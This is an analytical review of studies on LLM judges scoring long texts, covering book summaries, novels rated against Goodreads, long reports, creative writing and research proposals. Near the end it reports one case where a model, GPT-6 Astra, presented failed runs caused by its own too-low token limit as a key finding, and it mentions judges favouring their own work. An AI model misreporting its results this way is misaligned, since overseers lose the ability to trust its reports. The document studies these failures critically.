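The average score was negative for every combination of writer and judge, so the judges usually found the summaries written from the text more complete. But when Gemini wrote the summaries, *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25 in favor of memory. *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 for some combinations, and *Ulysses* had a positive score for most. Fu and colleagues conclude that models sometimes summarize a book better from memory than from its text.

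The judges' verdicts support a narrower conclusion because the prompt asked only which summary was more complete and which had events or characters missing from the other. It did not ask about accuracy, balance or order, and it did not include the book. A summary with five invented scenes could therefore beat an accurate one. The judges might have recognized the inventions from memory of these classics, but the experiment did not measure this. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study of summaries written from memory, reports that one judge rated every model highly because it gave little weight to aspects that other judges treated as critical.

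The order of the summaries is another problem, because the prompt always put the one written from memory first. A judge with a slight preference for the first text would favor that summary. GPT-4.1 gave the summaries from memory higher scores than Gemini did, whichever model had written them. This could reflect a different standard of completeness or just a preference for the first text. Judging each pair in both orders would have separated these explanations.

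There is evidence beyond the judges' scores for some of the exceptions. Fu and colleagues read samples for four of the books and generally agreed with the judges. They found that some of the summaries Gemini wrote from the text of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, perhaps because Gemini tended to go chapter by chapter through a work with many parts. A judge comparing two summaries can notice when one leaves out events that the other covers, but the comparison would not reveal events missing from both.

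## Scoring whole novels

A judge can check a summary against the book it condenses, but a novel has no such source, so researchers need another standard of quality to test a judge that scores novels. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, used readers' star ratings on Goodreads. Their LLM judges agreed with readers only slightly more often than chance, and agreed least after reading a whole book in one go.

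### Four ways to judge a novel

The benchmark, LongStoryEval, has 600 novels published between January 2024 and January 2025. They average 121,000 tokens, and the longest has 397,000. Every judge's training data ended in 2023, so none could have memorized the books or their reviews. Yang and Jin set aside 150 books for testing, whose average ratings range from 2.90 stars (*Remedial Magic*) to 4.62 (*The Women*).

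The judges gave each book an overall score from 0 to 100 and a score on each of eight criteria, including plot and structure, characters, writing, and enjoyment. Yang and Jin compared four procedures:

- One pass: the judge receives the entire book in one prompt and scores it. The judges could take in 128,000 tokens at most, so Yang and Jin tried this only on the books that fitted.
- Chapter scores: for each chapter, the judge receives the chapter, a plot summary of the earlier ones, and the book's title, genres and premise. The book's score is the average of its chapter scores.
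- Running verdict: the judge reads a chapter along with a summary of the story so far and its own earlier reviews and scores, which it then revises. The verdict after the last chapter is the book's score.
- Verdict on a summary: a model goes through the book chapter by chapter, updating a plot summary of up to 1,000 words and short profiles of the main characters. The judge scores the book from these and a few excerpts that show the writing style.

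The commercial models' scores varied between runs, even at settings meant to prevent this, so Yang and Jin averaged five runs. The table shows Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100, between each judge's overall scores and the readers' average ratings.

| Judge | One pass (some books) | Chapter scores | Running verdict | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 4.8 | 15.1 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
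| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 13.8 | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 12.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 11.6 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | – | 9.0 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| NovelCritique 8B (trained on reviews) | – | – | – | 27.7 |

If ties are ignored, these tau values can be converted to the share of book pairs that a judge puts in the same order as readers do, which is (1 + tau)/2. Guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o matched readers on about 53% of pairs in one pass, 58% from chapter scores, 55% with a running verdict and 57% from a summary. NovelCritique, a small model that Yang and Jin trained for the task, reached 64%.

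Agreement is also low outside novels. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an LLM judge with people on human-written stories. Tau exceeded 0.30 on only one of 11 subjective qualities, elaboration, which is closely related to length and level of detail.

### Why reading the whole book helped so little

Averaging chapter scores is a crude way to judge a novel's structure. If a judge gives the first 39 chapters of a 40-chapter novel 80 points each and the disastrous last chapter 40 points, the average is 79, although many readers would mark the whole book down for its ending. If averaging still works better than scoring the whole novel in one pass, the judges presumably gained little from reading the whole book at once.

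Chapter scoring can still capture some global structure, because the plot summary lets a judge notice that a chapter repeats an earlier scene or contradicts an earlier event, provided the summary mentions it. Averaging also reduces random error. If the errors in the chapter scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in the average of 40 scores has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The chapter method could therefore do better because it takes more measurements, even if each one contains less information about the book.

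The summary method is a better comparison because it also produces one verdict per run. GPT-4o scored 13.4 from a summary and 5.5 from the full text, and DeepSeek's results were similar. A thousand-word summary omits nearly all the prose but still lets the judge follow the story from beginning to end. The result suggests that these judges could make some use of a plot already condensed for them, but had trouble extracting it from 100,000 tokens themselves. Yang and Jin also had the judges summarize the whole book before critiquing it, but the critiques often remained generic.

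The numbers are too imprecise to settle the matter. If a judge scored 150 books at random, its tau (multiplied by 100) would vary with a standard deviation of about 5.5. GPT-4o's 15.2 from chapter scores is clearly better than chance, but the gap between 15.2 and 13.4 could easily be luck. One pass covered fewer books, so its score is less precise. If it covered half the test books, the standard deviation would be about 8, which is larger than the one-pass score. The other methods' results also include the longest novels, such as *Restless Stars* at more than 300,000 words, which one pass had to leave out. A fair comparison would run all four methods on the same books.

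For all six untrained judges, the running verdict ranked last of the three methods that covered every book. Yang and Jin noticed that a judge that liked the opening chapters tended to keep praising the book despite later problems, and one that disliked them tended to stay negative. This is a serious weakness in a judge of structure, since a reader often can't tell whether an opening works until the ending. The running verdict was also the most expensive method, at $499 for five rounds of scoring the test books with GPT-4o, compared with $416 for chapter scores and $94 for summaries.

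### Taste and structure in readers' ratings

People who rate a novel on Goodreads have chosen to read it, usually for pleasure, which is an advantage over some paid evaluations. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), for example, annotators judged each AI-written book from five randomly chosen passages, though the books averaged 49,000 words.

But a star rating also reflects taste. Five of the ten lowest-rated test books are labelled fantasy, compared with one of the ten highest-rated. For historical novels, the counts are one and four. Historical novelists may be better at plotting, but their readers may also be more generous or choose their books more carefully. *Random in Death* (4.47 stars) follows more than fifty earlier novels in its series, so most people who rate it probably liked the others. A judge that assessed structure perfectly could disagree with ratings like these.

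Many of the comparisons are also between books with similar ratings. About half the test books average between 3.5 and 4.0 stars, and misordering two books rated 3.69 and 3.70 lowers tau as much as misordering *Remedial Magic* and *The Women*, whose ratings are far apart.

The scores on separate criteria do not solve the problem, because Yang and Jin had no separate reader ratings for plot or writing and compared every criterion with the same overall star rating. GPT-4o's chapter-based scores correlated with that rating at 14.3 for plot, 16.7 for characters and 10.2 for writing. Yang and Jin conclude that plot and characters influence readers most, though they caution that the finding rests on one test set. Another explanation is that the judges are worse at assessing prose. When GPT-4o worked from summaries, its correlation for writing was only 4.5, perhaps because summaries preserve so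 little of the prose.

### A small model trained on reviews

NovelCritique started as Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weaker judges in the comparison. Yang and Jin trained it on 176,000 reader reviews of the 450 books outside the test set. An LLM first sorted each review's comments by criterion. People with strong opinions write more reviews, so the researchers then removed surplus reviews until the mix for each book matched its star ratings. Finally, they adjusted for strict and generous readers:

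adjusted rating = (rating − reader's mean) / reader's standard deviation × site's standard deviation + site's mean

Suppose a strict reader averages 3 stars with a standard deviation of 1, and the site averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.8. That reader's 4-star review becomes 1 × 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 stars.

NovelCritique reads a novel's title, genres, premise, summary and excerpts, then writes a review before giving a score. Its correlation is 27.7, compared with 12.4 for the untrained Llama model given the same kind of material. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, suggests from this result that training on relevant data may improve judges' agreement with people more than using a larger model.

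That seems right for predicting ratings. But the training did not give the model more of the book to read, so the gain must come from better use of the same information. Part of the gain could come from a better sense of which plots satisfy readers, and part from knowing which genres and premises get high ratings. Testing how well a model predicts ratings from the title, genres and premise alone would help separate the two, but Yang and Jin did not do this.

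NovelCritique's reviews give some reason to doubt that it assesses global structure. Its "Plot and Structure" section for *Mind Games*, a thriller that readers gave 4.35 stars, retells the story of a girl whose parents are murdered by a psychic. The section awards 4.5 stars but doesn't mention pacing, order or whether the ending follows from what came before.

### Critiques that would fit almost any book

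Yang and Jin found a different fault in many of the untrained judges, which wrote mostly about a story's strengths and little about its weaknesses, and so gave good scores to books that readers thought poor. Llama 3.1 8B described the characters in both *Remedial Magic* and *Mind Games* as "well-developed and complex", although readers rated the two books 1.45 stars apart. GPT-4o called the plot of *Remedial Magic* "intricate" and wrote that it progressed logically. It also made specific objections, including to the forced marriages at the end, but still gave the plot 3.5 stars, only half a star less than it gave the plot of *Mind Games*. NovelCritique's plot scores for the two books were a full star apart.

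The correlations are low because the models score good and bad books within a narrow range, where small random differences between runs can reverse their order. Generosity alone can't explain the low correlations, since adding a star to every book would not change their ranking. Asking explicitly for advantages and disadvantages did not fix the problem, because the models then became excessively critical.

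### Judges that can hold a whole novel

The untrained judges in LongStoryEval date from 2023 and 2024, and many newer models can take in far more than 128,000 tokens. There is good evidence that having the full novel helps some models answer questions about it. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,124 questions about 103 novels. When the book fitted into the prompt, supplying all of it raised accuracy by an average of 10.9 points over a single search for relevant passages, and by 4.4 points over repeated searches. Most models still struggled with very long books, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the main exception. However, these questions had definite answers, and a model that answers them correctly may still be unable to judge whether the plot works.

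Summarizing a novel is closer to judging it, because the summarizer must choose what matters. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 novels with plot summaries on Wikipedia. The novels averaged 147,173 tokens, and each model, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could accept more than 500,000. Another model matched every summary sentence to the chapters it described. The nine models emphasized the ends of the books more than the human summarizers did. If a judge weighs a novel in the same way, it could overlook a poorly structured middle when the ending is strong, but the experiment did not include quality scores.

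Some recent evaluations of long fiction still divide up the text, even with newer judges. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) tests NarraWorld, a memory system that helps a model write stories of at least 40,000 words in 14 chapters. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores each chapter separately, then gives a final verdict on a summary, so it never reads a complete story. Two people read 15 of the stories in full, and the Spearman correlation between their overall scores and the judge's was 0.55, or 0.61 for world-building and coherence. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Kendall's tau values for LongStoryEval, because Spearman's correlation is usually higher. With so few stories, the overall correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.83. The judge's scores were on average 5.7 points higher than the readers' on a 100-point scale.

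In a further experiment in the same paper, the researchers removed the component that organizes events into scenes and plotlines. The stories' coherence score fell from 92 to 75, while the score for avoiding forced metaphors fell by less than a point, so the judge was evidently not just marking everything down. But 14 of its 15 verdicts on each story concern a single chapter. If all 15 count equally, even a drop from 100 to 0 in the final verdict would lower the average by only 6.7 points, so most of the 17-point fall must have come from chapters that seemed less coherent on their own.

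*From Personas to Plot* (2026) asks its judges, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to comment on the whole story's logic, themes and character arcs, as well as on five random sections and five random sentences. The final measure adds all the comments together, so a plot that makes no sense could count for no more than one clumsy sentence.

None of these 2026 studies compares readers' ratings of published novels with scores from a judge that has read each novel in one pass. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests judges on much longer texts than most earlier benchmarks, but its texts average just over 9,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the LongStoryEval average. Rerunning LongStoryEval with current models would be risky because their training data may include the books or their reviews. Yang and Jin prepared a version that replaces the names of characters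 and places, but for copyright reasons it contains only summaries. Testing whether a newer judge benefits from reading the whole book would require the full text of novels published after the judge's training data ends.

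## Agreement with experts on long reports and creative writing

Expert scores on stated criteria offer a more specific comparison than star ratings, which don't show what the reader was rating. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* collects such scores for long texts in a benchmark called LongJudgeBench. The LLM judges it tested matched the experts on a little over half of the comparisons, though this figure understates some judges' agreement because ties count as errors. The benchmark also includes separate expert rankings for structure, and the judges' accuracy on these ranged from 15% to 82%.

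### Five kinds of long text

LongJudgeBench has 1,944 instances from five kinds of work: deep research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning, and systematic reviews in medicine. The texts average 9,250 tokens, or roughly 7,000 words. The last column of the table shows the average accuracy of all the judges.

| Dataset | Instances | Mean length (tokens) | What people judged | Accuracy (%) |
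|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 | 18,013 | Chinese research reports: coverage, insight, following instructions, readability | 64.6 |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 | 10,131 | Research reports: logical structure, presentation, bias | 44.6 |
| SurGE | 82 | 28,758 | Computer science surveys: structure and content, ranked separately | 56.5 (structure), 53.8 (content) |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 526 | 3,509 | Creative writing: creativity, style, emotional effect | 57.8 |
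| VerifyBench | 316 | 3,053 | Whether the final answer is correct | 67.4 |
| MA | 180 | 4,764 | Systematic reviews: insight | 49.8 |

There are fewer independent comparisons than instances. The 526 creative instances come from 263 pairs and the 180 medical ones from 90, with each pair shown in both orders. The 82 survey instances are 41 topics ranked once for structure and once for content. Many of the texts are also much shorter than the overall average. Half the reasoning chains have fewer than 1,700 tokens.

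The researchers tested eight judges: Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning, Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. The models date from 2024 to 2026, and none is a Claude or Gemini model. The researchers ran each judge in four settings: with a plain prompt, with a rubric, with reference material such as a model answer or an expert's report, and with both the rubric and reference material.

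That makes 32 combinations of judge and setting. Their mean accuracy was 56.4%, and only 12 exceeded 60%. Qwen3-Max with reference material did best, averaging 67.4%. However, that average excludes creative writing, which has no reference answers, and includes 82.9% on VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct answer and the judge only has to check whether the response agrees with it. Without VerifyBench, the average would be 64.3%.

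### Ties, failures and the chance level

For most of the datasets, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge and the experts rank the same text higher. When a judge scores reports one at a time, the researchers compare its scores for reports on the same task. A tie in the judge's scores counts as an error unless the experts' scores also tie exactly.

This rule heavily penalizes judges that use a coarse scale. RealDeepResearch has 16 reports for each of its 40 tasks, which makes 120 pairs per task. Suppose a judge gives 8 points to the eight best reports and 7 to the other eight. It has split the better half from the worse half perfectly, but 56 of the 120 pairs are tied. If the experts' scores contain no ties, the judge's accuracy is 64/120, or 53%.

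The judges' average of 44.6% on RealDeepResearch therefore doesn't mean they did worse than guessing. The researchers also report a version of Kendall's tau that doesn't count ties as disagreements, and on this dataset it was positive for all 32 combinations, between 0.14 and 0.29. GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt had an accuracy of only 35.4% but the highest tau. Evidently it gave many reports the same score but did relatively well on those it scored differently. Rubrics raised average accuracy on DeepResearch Bench from 55% to 71% but average tau only from 0.28 to 0.33, so much of their benefit there probably came from reducing ties.

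A judge also gets no credit if it refuses to answer or if the prompt exceeds its input limit. Some judges refused to score reports on criminal law. The surveys are a likely source of overlong prompts, because a judge ranks all four surveys on a topic together, and the four total 115,000 tokens on average. If such a prompt fails, the judge loses credit for all six pairs on that topic. These failures matter to a developer who needs a score for every text, but they don't show that the judge misread a text.

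The researchers compare the overall mean with a chance level of 50%, which doesn't suit every dataset:

- Creative writing: 50% is right, because every pair has a winner and the judge sees it in both orders.
- Surveys and research reports: 50% is right for a judge that ranks at random without ties. Random scores with ties would do worse.
- Systematic reviews: the experts' verdict can be a tie. If 9 of the 90 pairs were ties, a judge that always picked a winner at random would average 45%.
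- Reasoning chains: the judge labels each answer correct or incorrect, so chance depends on the mix. If 65% of the answers were wrong, a judge that rejected everything would score 65%.

For the medical reviews, almost all the results are consistent with guessing. Guessing on 90 pairs would usually give an accuracy between about 40% and 60%, and the 32 combinations ranged from 39% to 60%.

Experts don't always agree with one another either, so 100% is an unrealistic target. On DeepResearch Bench, agreement between the experts was 68.4%. With a rubric, every judge's agreement with the experts was about as high, between 69% and 72%. These figures slightly overstate how well the judges did relative to the experts, because the average of three experts' scores varies less than one expert's score and is therefore easier to match.

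### Ranking surveys by their structure

SurGE comes closest to testing judgments of global structure. For each of 41 topics, two doctoral researchers in computer science ranked four surveys by organization, hierarchy and logical structure, and separately by accuracy, coverage and depth. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the researchers.

| Judge | Structure, plain prompt | Structure, rubric | Structure, reference | Structure, both | Content, plain prompt |
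|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 70.7 | 80.1 | 82.1 | 49.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.7 | 63.4 | 79.7 | 70.7 | 78.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 | 56.1 | 75.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 64.6 | 74.4 | 56.1 | 43.9 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, no extended reasoning | 57.3 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 59.3 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.9 | 71.5 | 30.9 | 15.4 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 39.0 | 44.7 | 52.0 | 43.1 | 45.5 |
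| GPT-4o-mini | 22.8 | 27.6 | 42.3 | 51.2 | 28.0 |

With 41 topics, a judge that ranked the surveys at random would usually score between about 42% and 58%. Differences of a few points mean little, but luck can't explain why Qwen3-Max scored 82% with a reference and 50% with a reference and a rubric.

Ties and failed runs account for some of the lowest scores. Without ties, tau would be twice the accuracy minus one, so GPT-5.2's accuracy of 15.4% would give a tau of −0.69, a nearly reversed ranking. Its actual tau was −0.03, so most of its errors must have come from ties or failed runs, and it was right on about half of the pairs it did rank. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy of 70.7% would likewise give a tau of 0.41, but its actual tau was 0.65, so it reversed fewer pairs than its accuracy suggests.

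But some of the instability is real. Adding a rubric to the reference lowered Qwen3-Max's tau for structure from 0.64 to 0.17. With a rubric alone, GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts on 71.5% of pairs for structure but only 20.3% for content. The length of the surveys can't explain this difference, because both results come from the same surveys. GPT-5.2 distinguished the two criteria, but its tau for content was −0.29, which means it tended to rank the surveys' content in the opposite order to the experts.

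Even the best results might not require much understanding of structure, because the four surveys on a topic differ in obvious ways. One is a published survey written by people, which averages 23,419 tokens. Two come from elaborate writing systems and average 47,028 and 42,429 tokens. The fourth comes from a simple system that retrieves documents and writes from them, and averages 2,156. Suppose the experts always put the human survey first and the short one last. A judge that recognized those two and guessed between the others would get five of the six pairs right and the sixth half the time, or 92% accuracy. A judge that preferred longer surveys would get about 58%.

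Accuracy above 70% is therefore good evidence that a judge can tell a full survey from a thin one, or a published survey from a machine-written one, but weaker evidence that it can compare how two full-length surveys develop an argument. Results for the two long machine-written surveys alone would be more informative, as would testing the judge on the same survey with its sections in two different orders.

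RealDeepResearch could provide a sharper test of a different part of global structure. It generated reports with four styles of prompt, one of which planted superficial appeals to authority and hidden logical flaws. If the reports from that style inherited the flaws, comparing them with reports from clean prompts would show whether judges notice conclusions without proper support. However, the published accuracies combine all four styles, and they concern an overall score in which logical structure is one of three parts.

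### Longer texts and swapped candidates

To check whether accuracy falls with length, the researchers divided each dataset into four equal groups, from shortest to longest, and tested four judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) with a plain prompt. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench it peaked in the second-shortest group, and on the medical reviews it showed no clear pattern. Some judges did better on longer creative texts than on shorter ones.

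Length is also confounded with difficulty. SurGE measures the average length of the two surveys in each pair, so the shorter pairs will mostly be those that contain the 2,156-token survey, and these are probably also the easiest to rank. The longest pairs match the two elaborate systems against each other. Accuracy could therefore fall from the shortest group to the longest even if length itself did not affect the judge.

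A judge's verdict often depends on the order in which it sees the two candidates. The researchers presented each creative and medical pair twice, with the positions swapped, and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times, which means it preferred a different candidate each time. The table also gives an estimate of each judge's accuracy on the creative pairs where it chose the same candidate both times. A judge that switches candidates is right in one of the two orders, so its accuracy on those pairs is 50%. The estimate excludes them and assumes that the judge never declared a tie.

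| Judge | Contradictions, medical (%) | Contradictions, creative (%) | Accuracy, creative (%) | Accuracy when consistent, creative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23.3 | 10.6 | 55.9 | 57 |
| Qwen3-32B, no extended reasoning | 21.1 | 16.0 | 61.6 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.3 | 17.9 | 59.1 | 61 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 37.8 | 21.3 | 63.9 | 68 |
| Qwen3-Max | 38.9 | 43.0 | 58.8 | 65 |
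| GPT-5.2 | 55.6 | 46.0 | 52.7 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.6 | 62.0 | 58.4 | 72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.9 | 78.7 | 51.1 | 55 |

A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on half the pairs. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7%, so it must often have chosen by position.

Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had similar overall accuracy on creative writing, although Kimi was more consistent. Kimi rarely changed its verdict when the two pieces were swapped, but it was often wrong in both orders. DeepSeek changed its verdict on more than 60% of pairs, but was right on about 72% of the rest. A developer using DeepSeek could run both orders and keep only the stable verdicts, though that would leave most pairs undecided.

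### Well-organized reports that miss the question

The researchers describe two cases in which Qwen3-Max gave high scores to reports that experts marked down. In the first, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a chemistry program, for a catalyst whose molecules might be oriented in different ways. The hard part was choosing the field's direction given this uncertainty. Most of the report's approximately 12,000 tokens covered the program's general syntax, other software and background, and only a few sentences addressed the field's direction. Qwen3-Max gave the report 9.26 out of 10, while the experts gave it 5.87.

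In the second case, the user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, which Anthropic had recently released. Most of the report's 14,000 tokens were about a different feature, response streaming in Anthropic's Messages API. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85, while the experts gave it 5.37.

Both reports failed because they did not fit the question. Each could still have had sensible headings, a logical order and no contradictions, so a test that shuffled paragraphs or planted contradictions would not detect the problem.

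The two failures also have different causes. To mark down the chemistry report, the judge had to identify the central difficulty and notice how little of the whole report dealt with it, which no single paragraph could show. To mark down the second report, the judge had to know that the two technologies were different. Without that knowledge, a more careful reading would not have helped, because the report probably discussed the wrong technology consistently.

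The gap between the scores is less informative than it looks, because some judges score generously. If Qwen3-Max gave most reports about 9 and the experts gave most of them about 6, neither report would stand out in either set of scores. A fairer test would compare each report with one that does answer the same question, and check which one the judge prefers.

### Creative writing with the obvious errors removed

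The creative pairs in LongJudgeBench are a sample from WritingPreferenceBench, which Ying, Li and colleagues built to test taste separately from error detection (*Beyond Correctness*, 2025). They had twenty language models write responses to prompts in 51 categories, from poems to product reviews, and removed responses with factual errors, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too different. WritingPreferenceBench has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

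The table gives the percentage of pairs on which selected judges preferred the same text as the annotators. Random guessing would score 50%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Judge | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | Generative reward model | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Generative reward model | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Generative reward model | 56.8 | 50.3 |
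| RM-Mistral 7B | Sequence classifier | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | Sequence classifier | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | LLM judge | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus, extended thinking | LLM judge | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| OpenAI o3, high effort | LLM judge | 48.1 | 42.0 |

The paper's summary compares an average of 52.7% for four sequence classifiers with 81.8% for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. But 81.8% is the best generative model's score in English. All three generative models average 64.6% across both languages. The classifier average may also be wrong, because two of the classifiers, AceMath 7B and Skywork Gemma 2 27B, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres.

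The results from Ying and colleagues give only limited support to their conclusion that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning. Two of the generative models have about 7 billion parameters and write out their reasoning, but their English scores are 25 points apart. Among the 14 LLM judges, reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.08). In LongJudgeBench, extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on creative writing by about 3 points but lowered its average across all tasks by 5. The best generative model's training may matter more than its use of written reasoning.

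Length could have helped some judges. Although the researchers tried to match the texts in each pair, the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long texts account for much of the difference. The accuracy of a rule that always picked the longer text would show how much length could have helped.

Accuracy also varied by genre, which Ying and colleagues interpret as a sign that judges rely on superficial rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.0% of English poems but only 34.8% of scripts. Some genres are very small, though. The sequence classifiers' lowest and highest scores in any genre, 18.2% and 81.8%, both come from Chinese poetry and are consistent with 2 and 9 correct out of 11 pairs.

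The main limitation of this evidence on global structure is that the two texts in a pair may not differ in structure. The annotators considered structure and pacing, but on their scale a text that is well structured and complete yet predictable scores 2, and a creative one scores 3. In English, the median preferred text scored 3 and the median rejected text scored 2. Many pairs must therefore contain two well-structured texts, one more original than the other, and a judge could assess structure perfectly and still do poorly on them.

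### Research proposals and a judge's own work

A newer comparison with experts uses shorter documents but a much stronger judge. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only labels in which they reported strong confidence. This left 92 pairs of proposals. A human researcher would agree with an estimated 77% of the labels, while Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, agreed with 60%.

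The 60% figure comes from 92 pairs, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way. That puts it close to what guessing could produce and well below the human estimate. A recent, capable model can still disagree with experts about which proposal is better. The result doesn't isolate structure, though, because a coherent proposal can still address an unimportant problem or propose an experiment that won't work.

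A judge may also be biased when it wrote one of the texts. *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a Tech Times news article, reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more so. This matters to developers who use one model both to write reports and to compare them with reports from elsewhere. The judge may miss the same flaws as the writer, or it may favour its own style. Giving it two versions of its own report, one with a broken argument, would keep the style constant and test whether it detects the flaw.

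Tests by the research group Epoch AI suggest what a judge might overlook if it shares the writer's blind spots. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round of 11 tasks, including short research reports and experiment design. In one task, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a token limit, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader would have to connect the finding with the experiment's settings to see that it was unsupported. If GPT-6 Astra missed that connection while writing, it might well miss it again while grading,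 just as Claude 3 Opus caught none of the unfaithful claims in its own book summaries.

Judges' preference for their own output can't explain all their disagreement with experts. In LongJudgeBench's medical comparisons, both reviews in every pair came from systems using GPT-5, so no judge was choosing between its own work and another model's, yet agreement with experts was still close to chance.

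## Whether human labels measure global structure

A judge's agreement with experts, or with the preference labels that developers use to train reward models, is evidence that it assesses structure only if structure influenced the human choices. Suppose annotators compare the consistent version of the hospital's scanner report with the contradictory one. If 30% notice the contradiction and pick the consistent version, and the rest pick at random, the consistent version wins 65% of the comparisons. A judge that always picked the consistent version would match only 65% of these labels. A reward model that fitted the labels perfectly would score the consistent version log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, points higher. If 95% of the annotators had picked the consistent version, the gap would be 2.9 points.

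### How much annotators read

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked which words people read before they gave a preference. Annotators who agreed with each other read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed read 57%. The paper infers that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality. But two annotators can agree about a report even if both skipped the page containing its main flaw. If someone reads 58% of the scanner report, and reading one figure doesn't affect the chance of reading the other, the chance of reading both is 0.58², or 34%.

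Comparing long texts carefully takes annotators a long time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) timed seven annotators as each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. The median time was 5.2 minutes per pair, and individual annotators' medians ranged from under two minutes to seven. At the overall median pace, comparing two 3,000-word reports would take 35 minutes, and comparing two 7,000-word texts, about the average length in LongJudgeBench, would take 81 minutes. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), annotators spent about two minutes on each pair of answers and complained that even a paragraph was challenging.

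### The reasons people give

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare answers to questions from Reddit. The experts made 260 judgments of 140 pairs, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. About half the pairs contained a human answer and one from GPT-3, and the rest contained two human answers. The answers were long for the time. Human answers to history questions were the longest, averaging 356 words.

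In the four fields with more than one expert, agreement between experts ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Xu and colleagues argue that the experts disagreed because they gave different weight to different qualities, not because they made mistakes.

They also analysed 50 written justifications from their experts and 50 from crowd workers who had compared answers for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding reason in 12 of the experts' justifications and 6 of the crowd workers'. Crowd workers were more likely to choose an answer for being concise or specific. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding reason in both groups.

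Completeness depends on the whole answer, so the experts were not relying on local cues alone. "Easy to follow" is harder to interpret because it could mean clear sentences or a sensible order. The two groups also judged different questions, which may explain some of the contrast.

Some label sets leave out structure by design. For *LFQA-E* (2024), annotators extracted key information from a reference answer and checked which response contained more of it. The researchers focused on factuality and completeness because nearly all the responses were fluent. A judge could match those labels perfectly without assessing the order in which a response presents its information.

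### Confident writing hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowd workers to rate responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group to mark ten kinds of error. The responses were short news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models from 2022 and 2023. The workers earned 30 pence per pair rated, a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than 84 seconds.

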